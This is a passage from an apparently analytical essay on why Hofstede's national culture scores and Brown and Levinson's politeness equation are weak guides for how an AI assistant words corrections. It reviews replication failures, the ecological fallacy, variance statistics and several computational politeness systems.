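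Gerlach and Eriksson tested three scales of the 2013 version with 22,863 people, mostly students, in 57 countries. They repeated the calculation with a more closely matched group, the 8,620 female students aged 18 to 28, and compared the full sample's scores with the published ones:

| Dimension | Alpha, everyone | Alpha, young female students | Correlation with published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
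| Individualism | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Power distance | −0.71 | −0.34 | 0.17 |
| Indulgence | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The negative value for power distance is worse than four unrelated questions would have produced. It corresponds to an average correlation of about −0.12 between the questions, even after reversing the two that run the other way. A country that looks high in power distance on one question therefore tends to look slightly low on the others, so adding them up cancels part of what each one measures.

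An index can be useful even if its parts don't move together. A cost-of-living index, for example, combines rents and food prices, which often rise at different times. Hofstede made a similar argument in his reply to Spector and colleagues, resting his case on how well the total performs. But the total also performed badly in Gerlach and Eriksson's data, where all three correlations with the published scores were weak and the margin of error for each included zero.

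Hofstede wrote in 2013, in *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies*, that new samples cannot be expected to reproduce his published scores, although they usually reproduce the differences between countries. That doesn't defend the scores here, because a correlation tests only those differences and is unaffected by a shift that all countries share. The samples don't seem to be at fault either, since their results on a separate measure of how much people value autonomy correlated at 0.65 with those of the World Values Survey, which uses nationally representative samples. The students' lack of work experience is a more serious weakness, since many of the questions concern bosses and jobs.

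These results count most directly against the 2013 VSM questionnaire. The IBM scores came from different questions, so they could be sound even if the VSM scores are not. But a developer cannot rely on the VSM to add a missing country or update an old score. The individual question about having two bosses correlated most closely with the published power distance scores, at 0.54.

### Which dimensions reappear in other surveys

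Michael Minkov, who had been Hofstede's close collaborator and co-author, tested Hofstede's model in *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture* (2017), using existing data and a new survey of nearly 53,000 people in 56 countries. Individualism held up well when measured with better questions. Power distance looked like one aspect of collectivism rather than a separate dimension, so a module that applies one rule for each would count much of the same difference twice.

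The evidence did not support the uncertainty avoidance and masculinity dimensions. The questions for uncertainty avoidance did not form a consistent scale, and the published scores did not predict how much people in a country value job security or trust others. In countries where people gave more weight to "masculine" goals, they also tended to give more weight to "feminine" ones, although the masculinity dimension treats the two as opposites.

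Hofstede had studied attitudes to work, while much of Minkov's evidence came from broader surveys. *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach* (Minkov and Kaasa, 2020) therefore used questions about work goals and stress at work that resembled Hofstede's, with answers from more than 50,000 people in 47 countries. The answers again showed no dimension matching uncertainty avoidance or masculinity. Minkov and Kaasa concluded that both are artefacts of the IBM data, with no counterpart outside the company. The revised version of individualism replicated almost perfectly.

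Hofstede acknowledged in 2002 that replications usually confirm most of the dimensions, but that different replications confirm different ones. That limits their use to a developer, who needs to know which dimensions will hold for the system's users. The surveys by Minkov and Kaasa at least point to the same two dimensions to leave out.

Long-term orientation held up only after Minkov rebuilt it as "flexibility versus monumentalism", which contrasts cultures that value adaptability and self-improvement with cultures that value pride and a fixed sense of self. This version also replicated well, but a rule about planning for the future would need a new justification.

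Indulgence is harder to judge. Gerlach and Eriksson recommend continuing to take its scores from the World Values Survey instead of the VSM. Minkov left the dimension out of the revised model without explicitly rejecting it. The VSM question about moderation and having few desires barely correlated with the published scores (0.02), even though the dimension's other end is called "restraint".

### Japan and the United States change places

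Individualism has the best support of the six, but the published numbers for it now conflict. Komisarof and Akaliyski distinguish three versions of the model under Hofstede's name:

| Dimension | Hofstede's website | The Culture Factor's website | Revised Minkov-Hofstede model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Original scores | Minkov and Kaasa's scores | Revised |
| Power distance | Original scores | Same as Hofstede's | Merged with individualism |
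| Uncertainty avoidance | Original scores | Same as Hofstede's | Removed |
| Masculinity | Original scores | Same scores under a new name | Removed |
| Long-term orientation | World Values Survey scores | Minkov and Kaasa's scores under the old name | Revised and renamed |
| Indulgence | World Values Survey scores | Same as Hofstede's | Removed |

Many people look up country scores on the website of The Culture Factor, a consultancy formerly called Hofstede Insights. On 16 October 2023, the consultancy replaced its scores for individualism and long-term orientation. Japan's individualism score rose from 46 in Hofstede's table to 62 in the new one, while the United States' score fell from 91 to 60. The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions* suggest that American inequality has grown and that IBM's American sample, which was mostly white, may have made the old score too high.

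According to the same page, a rule of thumb is that a country below 50 is collectivist and a country above 50 is individualist, but a score means nothing without a comparison. A module that followed the rule of thumb might output "the report omits a quarter" for a Japanese user before the update and "you omitted a quarter" after it, even though the user had not changed. A technical error made the site display an older set of scores again in the first week of March 2025, so the scores a developer copied could also depend on the date.

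Recent research favours the new picture. Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues (2025) found in *Individualism–Collectivism* that Hofstede's scores substantially overestimate individualism in English-speaking countries and collectivism in East Asia. They built another index from nationally representative surveys, covering 102 countries and territories. Minkov co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent assessment of his revision, but measures from other research teams also favour it. According to the paper's online supplement, Hofstede's scores across 37 countries correlate at 0.70 to 0.79 with four newer measures of individualism or closely related values, while those newer measures correlate with one another at 0.81 to 0.92.

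The old scores separate highly individualist countries from highly collectivist ones fairly well, but they are unreliable for particular pairs, including Japan and the United States, the standard example in many intercultural training courses.

The revision also has problems. For 55 countries, the score comes from seven questions, one of which asks whether people arrive on time for meetings. For another 47, it comes from three questions about whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce are justifiable. Researchers may learn a lot from these answers about conformity and personal freedom in a society, but they are even less relevant than the IBM questions to how an assistant should word a correction to a business report.

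Komisarof, an American who has lived and worked in Japan for 27 years, finds it clearly more collectivist than the United States, whereas Akaliyski finds it far more individualist than people assume. They disagree partly about which groups count. The extended family has become less important in Japan, which suggests individualism, but many people remain strongly loyal to their companies and university clubs. Company loyalty is probably more relevant to an assistant that checks business documents, and an index that concentrates on family, religion and ethnic group could fail to measure it.

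### How the scores have aged

The IBM survey answers are more than fifty years old. Hofstede expected the differences between countries to last because he assumed the dimensions had centuries-old roots, and because he had kept only data that remained stable across two rounds of the survey. He also argued that countries change in parallel, so their order stays the same even if they all become more individualist.

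The best evidence on this comes from *Improving national cultural indices using a longitudinal meta-analysis of Hofstede's dimensions* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2012), which combined 451 studies with more than half a million participants and calculated separate scores for different periods. Gerlach and Eriksson report that these scores match Hofstede's original scores fairly closely, but that the match has weakened over time. This may be because cultures changed at different speeds or because later researchers used different questionnaires. The match may also be overstated, because studies that failed to reproduce Hofstede's results may have been harder to publish. Taras and colleagues tried to include unpublished work but did not test for this bias.

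If Hofstede is right that countries change in parallel, their ranking stays the same, but their scores can still change. This matters because many norm modules use fixed thresholds, such as DyCAC's 65. If every country became 20 points more individualist, Japan would move from 46 to 66 and receive a different directive, although its rank would be the same. A system that still used the old table would keep applying the old directive.

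### What a rule inherits

DyCAC's directives to be decisive and reduce ambiguity with a Japanese user come from masculinity and uncertainty avoidance, the two dimensions that Minkov and Kaasa could not find outside IBM. Individualism, which has much better support, has little influence on the reply. The simulated traders have the same weakness, because the comparison between American and Dutch agents depended mainly on masculinity.

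The scores also rest on stronger evidence for some countries than for others. In Hofstede's later books, the score for the Arabic-speaking countries is based on 79 IBM employees surveyed between 1967 and 1969 and 62 more surveyed between 1971 and 1973, in seven countries from Libya to Kuwait. Hofstede had left these countries out of the 1980 book because the samples were too small. For some other countries, experts estimated the scores without any survey.

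A lookup table stores all these scores in the same format, and the usual formulas and thresholds apply to them equally. A developer could at least record the source, date and sample size beside each score, and give poorly supported scores less influence on what the assistant writes. Leaving out the uncertainty avoidance and masculinity columns is safer.

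## What a national average says about one person

Even if every country score were accurate, and Japan's 54 on power distance correctly summarised its whole population's answers, the assistant that has found the missing quarter would still be writing to one person. Applying the average to that person requires a further inference, and sociologists have known since 1950 how badly such inferences can fail.

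### Immigrants and illiteracy in 1930

In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist W. S. Robinson used the 1930 United States census to compare two kinds of correlation. An individual correlation relates two facts about each person, such as birthplace and literacy. An ecological correlation relates two averages or percentages for each group, such as the percentage of a state's residents who are immigrants and the percentage who cannot read.

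Among people aged 10 or over, 9.9 per cent of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3.1 per cent of those born in the United States. Among individuals, the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was therefore positive, at 0.12. Across the 48 states, however, it was −0.53, so states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. When Robinson used the census's nine large regions instead of states, it was −0.62. In 2011, other researchers found errors in the state data and corrected −0.53 to −0.46.

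The sign flips because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate. Two invented states show how this works. In both, 10 per cent of immigrants are illiterate. In the first, immigrants make up 25 per cent of the population and 2 per cent of the native-born are illiterate, so the state's illiteracy rate is 4 per cent. In the second, immigrants make up 2 per cent of the population and 8 per cent of the native-born are illiterate, so the rate is about 8 per cent. Immigrants are less literate than the native-born in both states, yet the state with more immigrants has about half the illiteracy rate. Someone who had only the state totals could easily conclude that immigrants were more literate than the native-born.

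Robinson also derived the exact relation between the two correlations. Rearranged, it is:

individual correlation = ηX × ηY × ecological correlation + √(1 − ηX²) × √(1 − ηY²) × correlation within groups

Here ηX² is the fraction of the variation in the first characteristic that lies between groups, and ηY² is the same fraction for the second. If countries account for 5 per cent of the variation in both, the ecological correlation has a weight of 0.05 and the correlation within countries a weight of 0.95. Even a perfect correlation between country averages would add only 0.05 to the correlation among individuals.

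The 400 or so correlations that support Hofstede's scores compare countries. One of them, listed in his BBVA OpenMind essay, is that people walk faster in individualist countries, but it doesn't follow that the more individualistic of two colleagues in Tokyo walks faster.

Some researchers think Robinson's successors applied his lesson too broadly. Steel and Taras (2010), in *Culture as a consequence*, point out that later work traced the mismatch in Robinson's own examples to variables missing from the analysis, and that group data can support sound conclusions about individuals if the model is right. But they accept that this is difficult when the groups are nations, because a national average combines the effects of individual characteristics with those of schools, laws and political systems. A norm module that looks up a score has no model to separate these effects.

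### A group's value and a group's concept

The ecological fallacy covers two mistakes. McSweeney's *Fashion founded on a flaw* (2013) takes its terms for them from the psychologists Fons van de Vijver and Ype Poortinga. A level error is assigning a group's value to one person, as in "Japan scores 54, so this user scores 54". A structure error is describing a person with a concept that is only true of groups.

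A hung jury is an example of a structure error. It cannot agree on a verdict, so it is indecisive as a group, but it may be hung because its members are very decisive and disagree. In that case, interviewing the jurors more carefully wouldn't reveal indecision in any of them, since it exists only in the group.

Both this error and the simpler one are easy to make with Hofstede's dimensions. He explains in the BBVA OpenMind essay that answers to the questions behind a dimension correlate across country averages but usually not across individuals, where the relationship may even be reversed. Brewer and Venaik (2014), in *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research*, make the same point about both Hofstede's scales and those of GLOBE, the rival survey of managers in 62 countries. For example, in countries where employees often fear contradicting the boss, they might also care little,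 on average, about being consulted. But the most fearful employee in an office there might also be the most eager to be consulted, so "high power distance" would describe the country but not that employee.

Giving every user in Japan the same row of a locale table is a level error. DyCAC is more flexible, but rating one user's style on Hofstede's six dimensions risks a structure error. A user who writes formally may have none of the other attitudes that go with formality in comparisons between countries. Minkov and Hofstede wrote in 2011 that the dimensions are "meaningless as descriptors of individuals".

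Many researchers have nevertheless applied national averages to individuals. Hofstede cites a review of 180 studies, of which 100 had applied national dimensions to individuals. Steel and Taras cite another review, in which 79 per cent of 210 cross-cultural studies used nationality or country of residence as a proxy for culture.

Hofstede may be partly responsible for people applying his national dimensions to individuals. In *On the misuse of national culture dimensions*, Brewer and Venaik (2012) object to this use of his and GLOBE's dimensions in research and teaching. According to McSweeney, they show with examples that Hofstede and the GLOBE researchers explicitly warn against the ecological fallacy and then commit it, both in defining their dimensions and in discussing their findings. The mistake is easy to make because Hofstede's definition of power distance sounds like a description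 of the attitudes of a society's less powerful members. Brewer and Venaik argue that readers can hardly be expected to separate the national level from the individual level when the original researchers do not.

This mistake can keep someone from getting a job. McSweeney repeats a report that the chairman of DaimlerChrysler decided against appointing a Japanese manager to a plant in India because "Shinto culture" and "Hindu culture" do not go together. Most of the plant's workers were Muslims, and the same reasoning would have ruled out even a Japanese Buddhist with an American business degree.

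### How much of the variation lies between countries

An average can still be useful for guessing about individuals if the members of the group are alike. The usual measure of this is the between-country share, the fraction of all variation among individuals that differences between country averages account for:

r = variance of country averages ÷ (variance of country averages + average variance within countries)

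If everyone in a country gave the same answer, r would be 1. If every country had the same average, it would be 0.

Hofstede acknowledged in 1980 that nationality accounted for only 4.2 per cent of the variance in his data. McSweeney reports that the management scholars Barry Gerhart and Meiyu Fang recalculated the figure in 2005 and found about 2 to 4 per cent. For individualism, McSweeney takes a figure of 1.2 per cent from a large review by the psychologist Daphna Oyserman and colleagues. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and found that a much higher share of the variation, 16 to 21 per cent depending on the dimension, lay between countries.

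Most of the gap probably arises because Hofstede's figure concerns the answers of individuals, while each data point in the meta-analysis is the average of a sample. When 100 Japanese students answer a questionnaire, most of the differences among them cancel out in the average. The remaining variation within Japan is mainly between samples, such as students and managers. Including the differences among the people in each sample would lower the share, so 20 per cent is too high for individuals.

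The lowest figures may be too low, because people answer surveys carelessly or inconsistently, and this noise counts as variation within countries. If half of the variation in the IBM answers were noise, nationality would account for 8.4 per cent of the rest. The figures also depend on who was surveyed. Hofstede compared people with similar jobs at one company, whereas the meta-analysis mixed workers, students and managers, which can increase differences both within and between countries.

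The wording of the questions can have a large effect too. Gerhart notes in *How Much Does National Culture Constrain Organizational Culture?* (2008) that Hofstede asked people about their own values and work, while GLOBE asked them to describe their society. People describing their society may report what they consider typical, or even a stereotype, and so agree with their compatriots more than their own values would suggest. A high share in such a survey could mean only that people know the same stereotypes.

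None of these figures isolates culture, so the effect of country is only an upper limit on the effect of national culture. Gerhart estimated both from GLOBE's data on the practices of 951 organisations. Country accounted for 23 per cent of the variation among organisations, but national culture scores for only 6 per cent. A norm module that uses culture scores is therefore likely to capture only part of the effect of country.

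Occupation sometimes explains more of the variation in work values than country does. In the 558 studies, seven occupational groups accounted for about half of the variation in power distance between samples. Country explained more of the variation in masculinity, at 18.5 per cent against 12.8 for occupation. Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away. These figures also describe sample averages, so they exaggerate what a job title reveals about one person. A rule for "accountants" would still apply a group average to an individual, although the error might be smaller.

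### Comparing two people

If we assume that individual values follow a bell curve in every country and that the curves are equally wide, a share of 4.2 per cent translates into a prediction about people. Set the total variance at 1, so that the variance between countries is r and the variance within each country is 1 − r. Take one country whose average is one between-country standard deviation above the overall mean and another whose average is one below it. These two countries are quite different, with averages 2√r apart.

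Pick one person at random from each. The difference between the two people has an average of 2√r and a variance of 2(1 − r), since each person contributes 1 − r. Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives the probability that the person from the higher-scoring country has the higher value:

probability = Φ(√(2r ÷ (1 − r)))

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the fraction of a bell curve that lies below a given point.

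The share also determines how much knowing a person's country improves a guess about them. Without the country, the best guess is the overall mean, and the typical error (the standard deviation of the errors) is 1. If the country is known, the best guess is its average, and the typical error falls to √(1 − r), an improvement of 1 − √(1 − r).

| Between-country share | How often the person from the higher-scoring country has the higher value | Reduction in typical error |
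|---|---|---|
| 1.2 per cent | 56 times in 100 | 0.6 per cent |
| 4.2 per cent | 62 times in 100 | 2 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 76 times in 100 | 11 per cent |

A coin toss would be right 50 times in 100. Even at 20 per cent, the person from the country with the lower average has the higher value in about a quarter of all pairs.

Japan and the United States have much closer power distance scores than the two countries in this calculation. If the standard deviation across countries is about 20 points, the 14-point difference between Japan and the United States is 0.7 standard deviations. A random Japanese person would then have a higher value than a random American about 54 times in 100 if 4.2 per cent of the variance is between countries, and about 60 times in 100 if 20 per cent is.

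The same figures show how widely a simulation should spread its citizens around the country score. If the standard deviation between countries is 20 points and 20 per cent of the variance lies between countries, the standard deviation within each country is 40 points. If only 4.2 per cent of the variance lies between countries, the standard deviation within each is about 96. Individual scores can fall far outside the 0 to 100 range because the scoring formula multiplies small differences between answers by 25 or 35. A simulation that used a standard deviation of 5 or 10 would make people from the same country far too alike and greatly exaggerate how much they differ from foreigners.

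The equal bell curves are a simplification, because individuals vary more in some countries than in others. Gerhart notes that neither Hofstede nor GLOBE reported how much individuals vary within each country, so a developer cannot tell from the published scores whether Japan's average describes Japanese users better than Brazil's describes Brazilian users.

### When the average is still useful

Hofstede argued in 1980 that even "relatively small shifts of group means" may have considerable consequences for groups and institutions (quoted in Wright and Van de Voorde, 2007, *Multi-Level Issues in International HRM*). His point holds even when the share is 4.2 per cent. In the same two countries, people with an unusually strong preference for deference, more than two within-country standard deviations above the overall mean, make up about 3.7 per cent of the population in the higher-scoring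 country and 1.4 per cent in the lower-scoring one. That difference matters to a company estimating how many complaints about rude messages its staff will have to handle, though it is almost no help in predicting what the next user will prefer.

Choosing a default setting for a whole country is also a decision about a population. If the assistant had to write to every user in Japan in the same way, it would make sense to consider their average preference. But an assistant that can treat users differently gives up that advantage when it applies the average to all of them.

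Another defence is that a weak clue is better than none, and Hofstede called nations "better than nothing" as units of comparison. Guessing a person's value from a country average isn't a fallacy if the guess includes a realistic margin of error, so McSweeney goes too far in treating all such inferences as illogical. Gerhart, who is sceptical of strong claims about national culture, points out that 6 per cent of variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.24, about as high as that of some tests employers use to select staff. Hofstede's 4.2 per cent corresponds to 0.20.

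How much such a clue should change the assistant's behaviour depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose that half of all people prefer softened criticism, and that this preference follows nationality as closely as the IBM answers did. In the higher-scoring of the two countries, about 58 people in 100 would prefer it. If wrongly softening a message did as much harm as wrongly being blunt, the assistant should soften its message there, which would please 8 more users in 100 than tossing a coin. But if wrong softening did more than 1.4 times as much harm (58 divided by 42), the assistant should use plain wording even in that country. Sending a client a report that omits a whole quarter's costs does much more harm than a brusque sentence, so the country clue, though real, is too weak to justify softening this message.

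Country is a much better guide to conventions than to values. McSweeney, who rejects almost every other inference from nation to individual, gives as examples the rules against driving on the left in Germany and drinking alcohol publicly in Saudi Arabia. Taras and colleagues limit their conclusion to values and allow that country may be the best proxy for language and customs. If 90 per cent of the variation in some habit lay between countries, knowing a person's country would reduce the typical error in predicting that habit by 68 per cent. Uniform behaviour doesn't require shared values, because laws, penalties and the need to coordinate can produce it among people whose values differ.

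An assistant can also learn about a user's surroundings from the user's country. When researchers reanalysed Robinson's census data in 2009, they found that states with legal racial segregation had higher illiteracy among both black and white residents, with a stronger effect on black residents, as Harvard Medical School reported, so where people lived mattered as well as their race. Similarly, a Japanese user who likes blunt comments may have to forward the assistant's message to a manager who does not. Information about local offices would help here, but Japan's power distance score is a poor substitute for it.

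Many Japanese companies end their financial year in March, so the fourth quarter in the user's report could run from January to March instead of October to December. An assistant that knows this can check which months are missing before it writes, regardless of the user's attitude to hierarchy. For this task, that fact may be more useful than anything about Japanese politeness.

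## How the politeness equation chooses words and where it fails

Politeness theory starts from who is writing to whom and about what, facts that a national average leaves out, so it needs no country score. Brown and Levinson's equation turns these facts into one number, which determines the way of speaking. The same user could therefore get a plain sentence about a spelling mistake and a careful one about a missing quarter.

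### One sum and five strategies

W = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R

W is how seriously an act threatens face. S is the speaker and H the hearer. D is the social distance between them, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much the act counts as an imposition in their culture. The order of the letters in P(H,S) matters, because a program that used the speaker's power over the hearer instead would produce the most deferential wording for the hearers with the least power.

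As W rises, the speaker moves down a list of five strategies:

| Strategy | Wording for the faulty report |
|---|---|
| Say it baldly | "The total on page 4 is wrong. It omits the fourth quarter." |
| Positive politeness | "This is nearly there! Let's just add the fourth quarter to the total on page 4." |
| Negative politeness | "I'm sorry to raise this so late, but could the total on page 4 be missing a quarter?" |
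| Hint (off record) | "Totals like the one on page 4 can be tricky." |
| Don't do the act | Silence |

In *Universals in language usage*, Brown and Levinson (1978) based this model on a detailed study of three unrelated languages: English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico. They offered it to explain why speakers of all three soften what they say in such similar ways. In *Politeness*, the book version, Brown and Levinson (1987) assume that each term runs from 1 to some small number, which they don't specify. They also write that simply adding the terms works surprisingly well, although the terms may actually combine in a more complex way.

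The last options on the list, hinting and saying nothing, are dangerous for an assistant that checks reports. A user can easily miss a hint, and if the assistant stays silent, the error goes to the client. W doesn't measure what the hearer loses by missing the point. Brown and Levinson do accept bald speech in emergencies and in warnings that serve the hearer's own interest, but these exceptions sit outside the equation, so a developer who codes only the equation leaves them out.

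### A friend, a superior and the engineer's numbers

Walker, Cahn and Whittaker's *Improvising Linguistic Style* (1997) supplied the missing numbers and described what was apparently the first program to use the theory. Each term runs from 0 to 50. A total of up to 50 leads to a direct statement, 51 to 80 to positive politeness, 81 to 120 to negative politeness and 121 to 150 to a hint. The paper mentions silence only in a footnote. R depends on the kind of act: 5 for accepting a request, 15 for informing, 25 for making an offer, 35 for rejecting what someone has said and 45 for asking someone to do something.

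Their example was a scene from the film *Casablanca* in which Victor Laszlo orders two drinks. If the waiter is an old friend, D is 4 and P is 0, so W is 49 and Laszlo says, "Bring us two cointreaux." Two more points of distance would take W to 51, and Laszlo might then say, "You'd like to bring us two cointreaux, wouldn't you?"

Suppose that a person, and not a machine, has found the missing quarter. Criticism isn't on Walker and colleagues' list of acts, but the 35 for rejecting what someone has said is a reasonable substitute. With invented values for distance and power, the sums are:

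| Who wrote the report | D | P | R | W | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A close friend | 5 | 0 | 35 | 40 | Say it baldly |
| A colleague | 15 | 10 | 35 | 60 | Positive politeness |
| A superior | 30 | 40 | 35 | 105 | Negative politeness |

These results seem sensible, but they depend on choices that don't come from any theory. If the program treats the message as information instead of criticism, R falls to 15 and the colleague's total to 40, so the colleague gets the bald sentence. If the engineer moves the last cut-off from 120 to 100, the superior gets only a hint. Walker and colleagues say that their values illustrate the model, and that a developer would have to find the real ones by studying the culture in question.

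The sum also makes distance and power interchangeable. A stranger of equal rank (D = 40, P = 0) and a close friend who is also the boss (D = 0, P = 40) get the same total and therefore the same strategy, though most people would probably write to them differently.

### Later systems

Walker and colleagues wanted characters with personality, so an odd result could be useful. In one version, when Laszlo, the customer, was speaking, they set both his social distance from the waiter and the waiter's power over him to 40. When the waiter was speaking, they set both terms to 0. Laszlo became timid, and the waiter answered an order with "Yes, if I must." Later developers wanted the theory to produce appropriate behaviour, which is a harder standard to meet.

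Miller, Wu and Funk (2008), in *A Computational Approach to Etiquette*, kept the universal formula and put cultural differences into separate libraries that a developer can swap. In their model, how polite an act seems depends on the balance between the threat it poses and the "redress" that softens it, such as apologizing, bowing or removing a hat. Each library supplies the values for one culture. For example, suppose a request has a threat of 60. An apology with a value of 55 in one library would nearly cancel the threat, but if another library gave the same apology a value of 30, the request would still sound rude.

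Swappable libraries save development work, and they put the cultural assumptions where a reviewer can find them. But giving "Japan" its own library creates another table with one row per country, with all the problems of applying a group average to one person. Swappable libraries also make the formula hard to refute. If a library can give any value to any act, almost any observation will fit, so the model's success is weak evidence that the theory is universal.

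The team ran experiments that could have contradicted the model. They gave participants from several cultures directives that varied in politeness, while controlling the speaker's power and social distance and the size of the imposition. Politeness clearly affected whether people complied. It also tended to improve their trust in the speaker and their view of the speaker's competence. The model predicted the effects of social distance well, but the effects of power less accurately.

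This matters for the faulty report because the assistant needs the user to fix the total. Polite wording may help, but single words probably have little effect. In the 12 experiments of *Please and no, thank you*, people complied with polite requests more than they wanted to, by 0.95 standard deviations. Adding a polite word to a request raised compliance by only 0.11, which was not statistically significant. A large collection of requests from Wikipedia and the question site Stack Exchange supports the broad outlines of politeness theory, but the effect of "please" depends on its position in the sentence and the other polite words around it. A module that just inserts "please" when W passes some threshold is therefore unlikely to have much effect.

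Two systems drop most of the equation. The Virtual Guide, which de Jong, Theune and Hofs (2008), in *Politeness and Alignment in Dialogues with a Virtual Guide*, built to give directions in a simulated theatre, takes its level of politeness from the user:

new politeness = α × old politeness + (1 − α) × politeness of the user's last utterance

The politeness scale runs from −5 to 5, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the guide adapts. "Show me the hall" scores −3. If the guide was neutral and α is 0.5, its politeness falls to −1.5, and it might say just "Try again?" when speech recognition fails. Some scores come from 24 people who rated Dutch ways of asking someone to close a door, and the rest come partly from the developers' intuition. The guide doesn't have to guess about power or culture. However, it treats the user's style as a request for the same style in return, and a manager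 who writes curtly to staff may not want them to write curtly back.

A Japanese spoken dialogue system from 2025 uses only the distance term, D, from the politeness equation. It calculates D by dividing a personality setting, from 1 to 5, by the summed similarity of the facts that the robot and the user have shared. With a setting of 3 and two shared facts of similarity 0.5, D is 3. After ten such facts, it is 0.6. As D falls, the system replaces formal, indirect phrases with casual ones, changing the mixture at 3.60, 1.20 and 0.45. These cut-offs follow Edward Hall's theory of personal space, where they are physical distances between people in metres. D has no unit, so there's no obvious reason why the system's wording should change at the same numbers.

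Twenty people watched the robot talk with two simulated users, and 70 per cent correctly identified the conversation in which distance fell more. Asked which level of distance they would want for themselves, 15 per cent had no preference and the rest split almost evenly. The experiment shows that people notice the adjustment, but it gives little support to any one default. Without a term for power, the system would also write the same way to a new intern and a new director.

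### How people weigh power and distance

Gupta, Walker and Romano tested the equation more directly with POLLy, a system for teaching English through conversations about cooking. In *Generating Politeness in Task Based Interaction* (2007), they asked 11 British and 15 Indian participants to rate 84 sentences as if a cooking partner had said them. The five-point scale ran from "excessively rude" to "excessively overpolite", with "just right" in the middle. The partner was a friend in half of the tasks and a stranger in the other half.

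Sentences from the friend scored 3.0 on average and sentences from the stranger 2.4. This supports the equation's distance term, because a stranger has to be more polite than a friend to seem equally polite. Indian participants rated requests as more polite than British participants did, but both groups put the four strategies in the same order.

In 2008 the same team, Gupta, Walker and Romano, compared the effects of distance and power in *Using a Shared Representation to Generate Action and Social Language*. They asked 17 Indian and 17 British participants to imagine that the partner was either a stranger or a junior colleague. The stranger is distant but has no special reason to defer to the participant, while the junior colleague is familiar but has less power. The researchers expected power to matter more, because a boss can punish rudeness and a stranger usually cannot.

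On average, it made almost no difference who was speaking. Sentences from the junior colleague scored 2.7 and those from the stranger 2.8. But individuals differed:

| Who seemed more polite overall | British participants | Indian participants |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger | 6 | 10 |
| The junior colleague | 6 | 6 |
| Both equally | 5 | 1 |

Gupta and colleagues concluded that people give power and distance different weights, whereas the equation weights them equally. One participant wrote that you might be rude to a stranger after a bad day but never to your boss. Another expected more respect from junior colleagues, so an ordinary sentence could seem rude if a junior colleague said it.

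The comments support this conclusion better than the numbers do. Even if everyone gave the two terms equal weight, small inconsistencies in their ratings would lead some people to favour the stranger and others the colleague, much as the British participants did. The researchers would have needed to repeat the test with the same people to separate lasting differences from noise. They also tested only two of the four combinations of high and low power and distance, which isn't enough to estimate both weights.

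An email experiment provides better evidence on power. The researchers asked 220 Korean and British participants to decline a request from either a senior or a junior colleague. The Koreans wrote more politely to the senior person, but seniority made no difference to how politely the British wrote. The two groups differed only when they were writing to someone senior. A developer could represent this with a weighted sum:

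W = a × D + b × P + R

Here b would be higher for the average Korean participant than for the average British one. If Miller and colleagues' participants came from cultures with different values of b, that might also explain why their model predicted power less well than distance.

A developer can correct the weights without abandoning the equation. Gupta and colleagues also suggest changing the equation itself, arguing that power matters less between people who are close. This would require another term that multiplies power by distance. Brown and Levinson's remark about a more complex combination allows for such a term, although each added term needs more data.

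### The power of a user over a machine

A developer also needs values of D and P for an assistant and its user, which the theory doesn't supply. Lumer and Buschmeier (2022), in *Perception of Power and Distance in Human-Human and Human-Robot Role-Based Relations*, asked 88 German speakers to rate imaginary relationships. Half rated relationships between two people, and the others rated relationships between a person and a robot. Participants generally thought a person had more power over a robot than over another person in a similar role, and was more distant from the robot. There were exceptions in public places, where they thought a robot parking inspector had about as much authority as a human one.

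A developer who took this literally might give the assistant a D of 40 and a P of 45. With an R of 35, W would be 120, one point below the threshold for a hint. The more clearly users saw the assistant as a machine under their control, the vaguer its corrections would become, which seems backwards. Lumer and Buschmeier interpret the distance as a sign that people think robots are for tasks, not company. That is a good reason for a robot to be brief, but in the equation distance always makes speech less direct.

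Measuring the terms was difficult too. The study measured power with one question about authority and one about equal status, and distance with one about closeness and one about social distance. The questions in each pair gave different results, so the researchers kept only authority and closeness. People may have found the other two questions too abstract, or "power" and "distance" may each cover several things that a single number cannot represent.

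### Hints that sound rude

Better measurements could improve D, P, R and their weights. They cannot help if the list of strategies is in the wrong order.

In both POLLy experiments, participants rated hints as the rudest strategy, ruder even than bald statements, and negative politeness as the most polite. In theory, hints should be the most polite because they leave the hearer free to ignore them. POLLy's hints included "Someone should have washed the dishes", which sounds like a complaint. Gupta and colleagues blame the system because it could not produce the subtler hints that Brown and Levinson describe. Their explanation is fair, but other researchers had already found in the 1980s that people considered conventional indirect requests, such as "Could you...?", more polite than hints. A hint also imposes on the hearer, who has to work out what the speaker wants.

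Brown and Levinson partly conceded the point in the introduction to their 1987 book, writing that they may have been wrong to rank positive politeness, negative politeness and hints on a single scale as if each excluded the others. People do mix them. For example, "Great work on this! Sorry to be a nuisance, but could you check page 4?" is both friendly and reluctant, so it belongs in two rows of the list.

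The concession only slightly weakens the theory as an explanation of why languages have similar polite phrases. It is a bigger problem for a program that uses W to pick a row, because raising W could make the output both ruder and less clear. For the faulty report, a developer should remove the last two rows and choose among the first three.

### Polite forms where nothing threatens face

The linguists Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide used Japanese to raise a different objection. Matsumoto's example is the sentence "Today is Saturday," which in Japanese can end in *da* with a friend, *desu* with most acquaintances or *de gozaimasu* on very formal occasions. The statement threatens nobody, but the speaker has to choose an ending, and the choice expresses a relationship with the listener. Ide called the principle behind such choices *wakimae*, or discernment. Speakers recognise their position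 in a situation and use the form that suits it, instead of calculating how to soften a particular threat.

A defender of the equation could reply that every utterance imposes a little. Walker and colleagues give R a value of 15 even for plain information, because information affects what the hearer believes. Even if R were 0, the sum of distance and power could still determine the ending.

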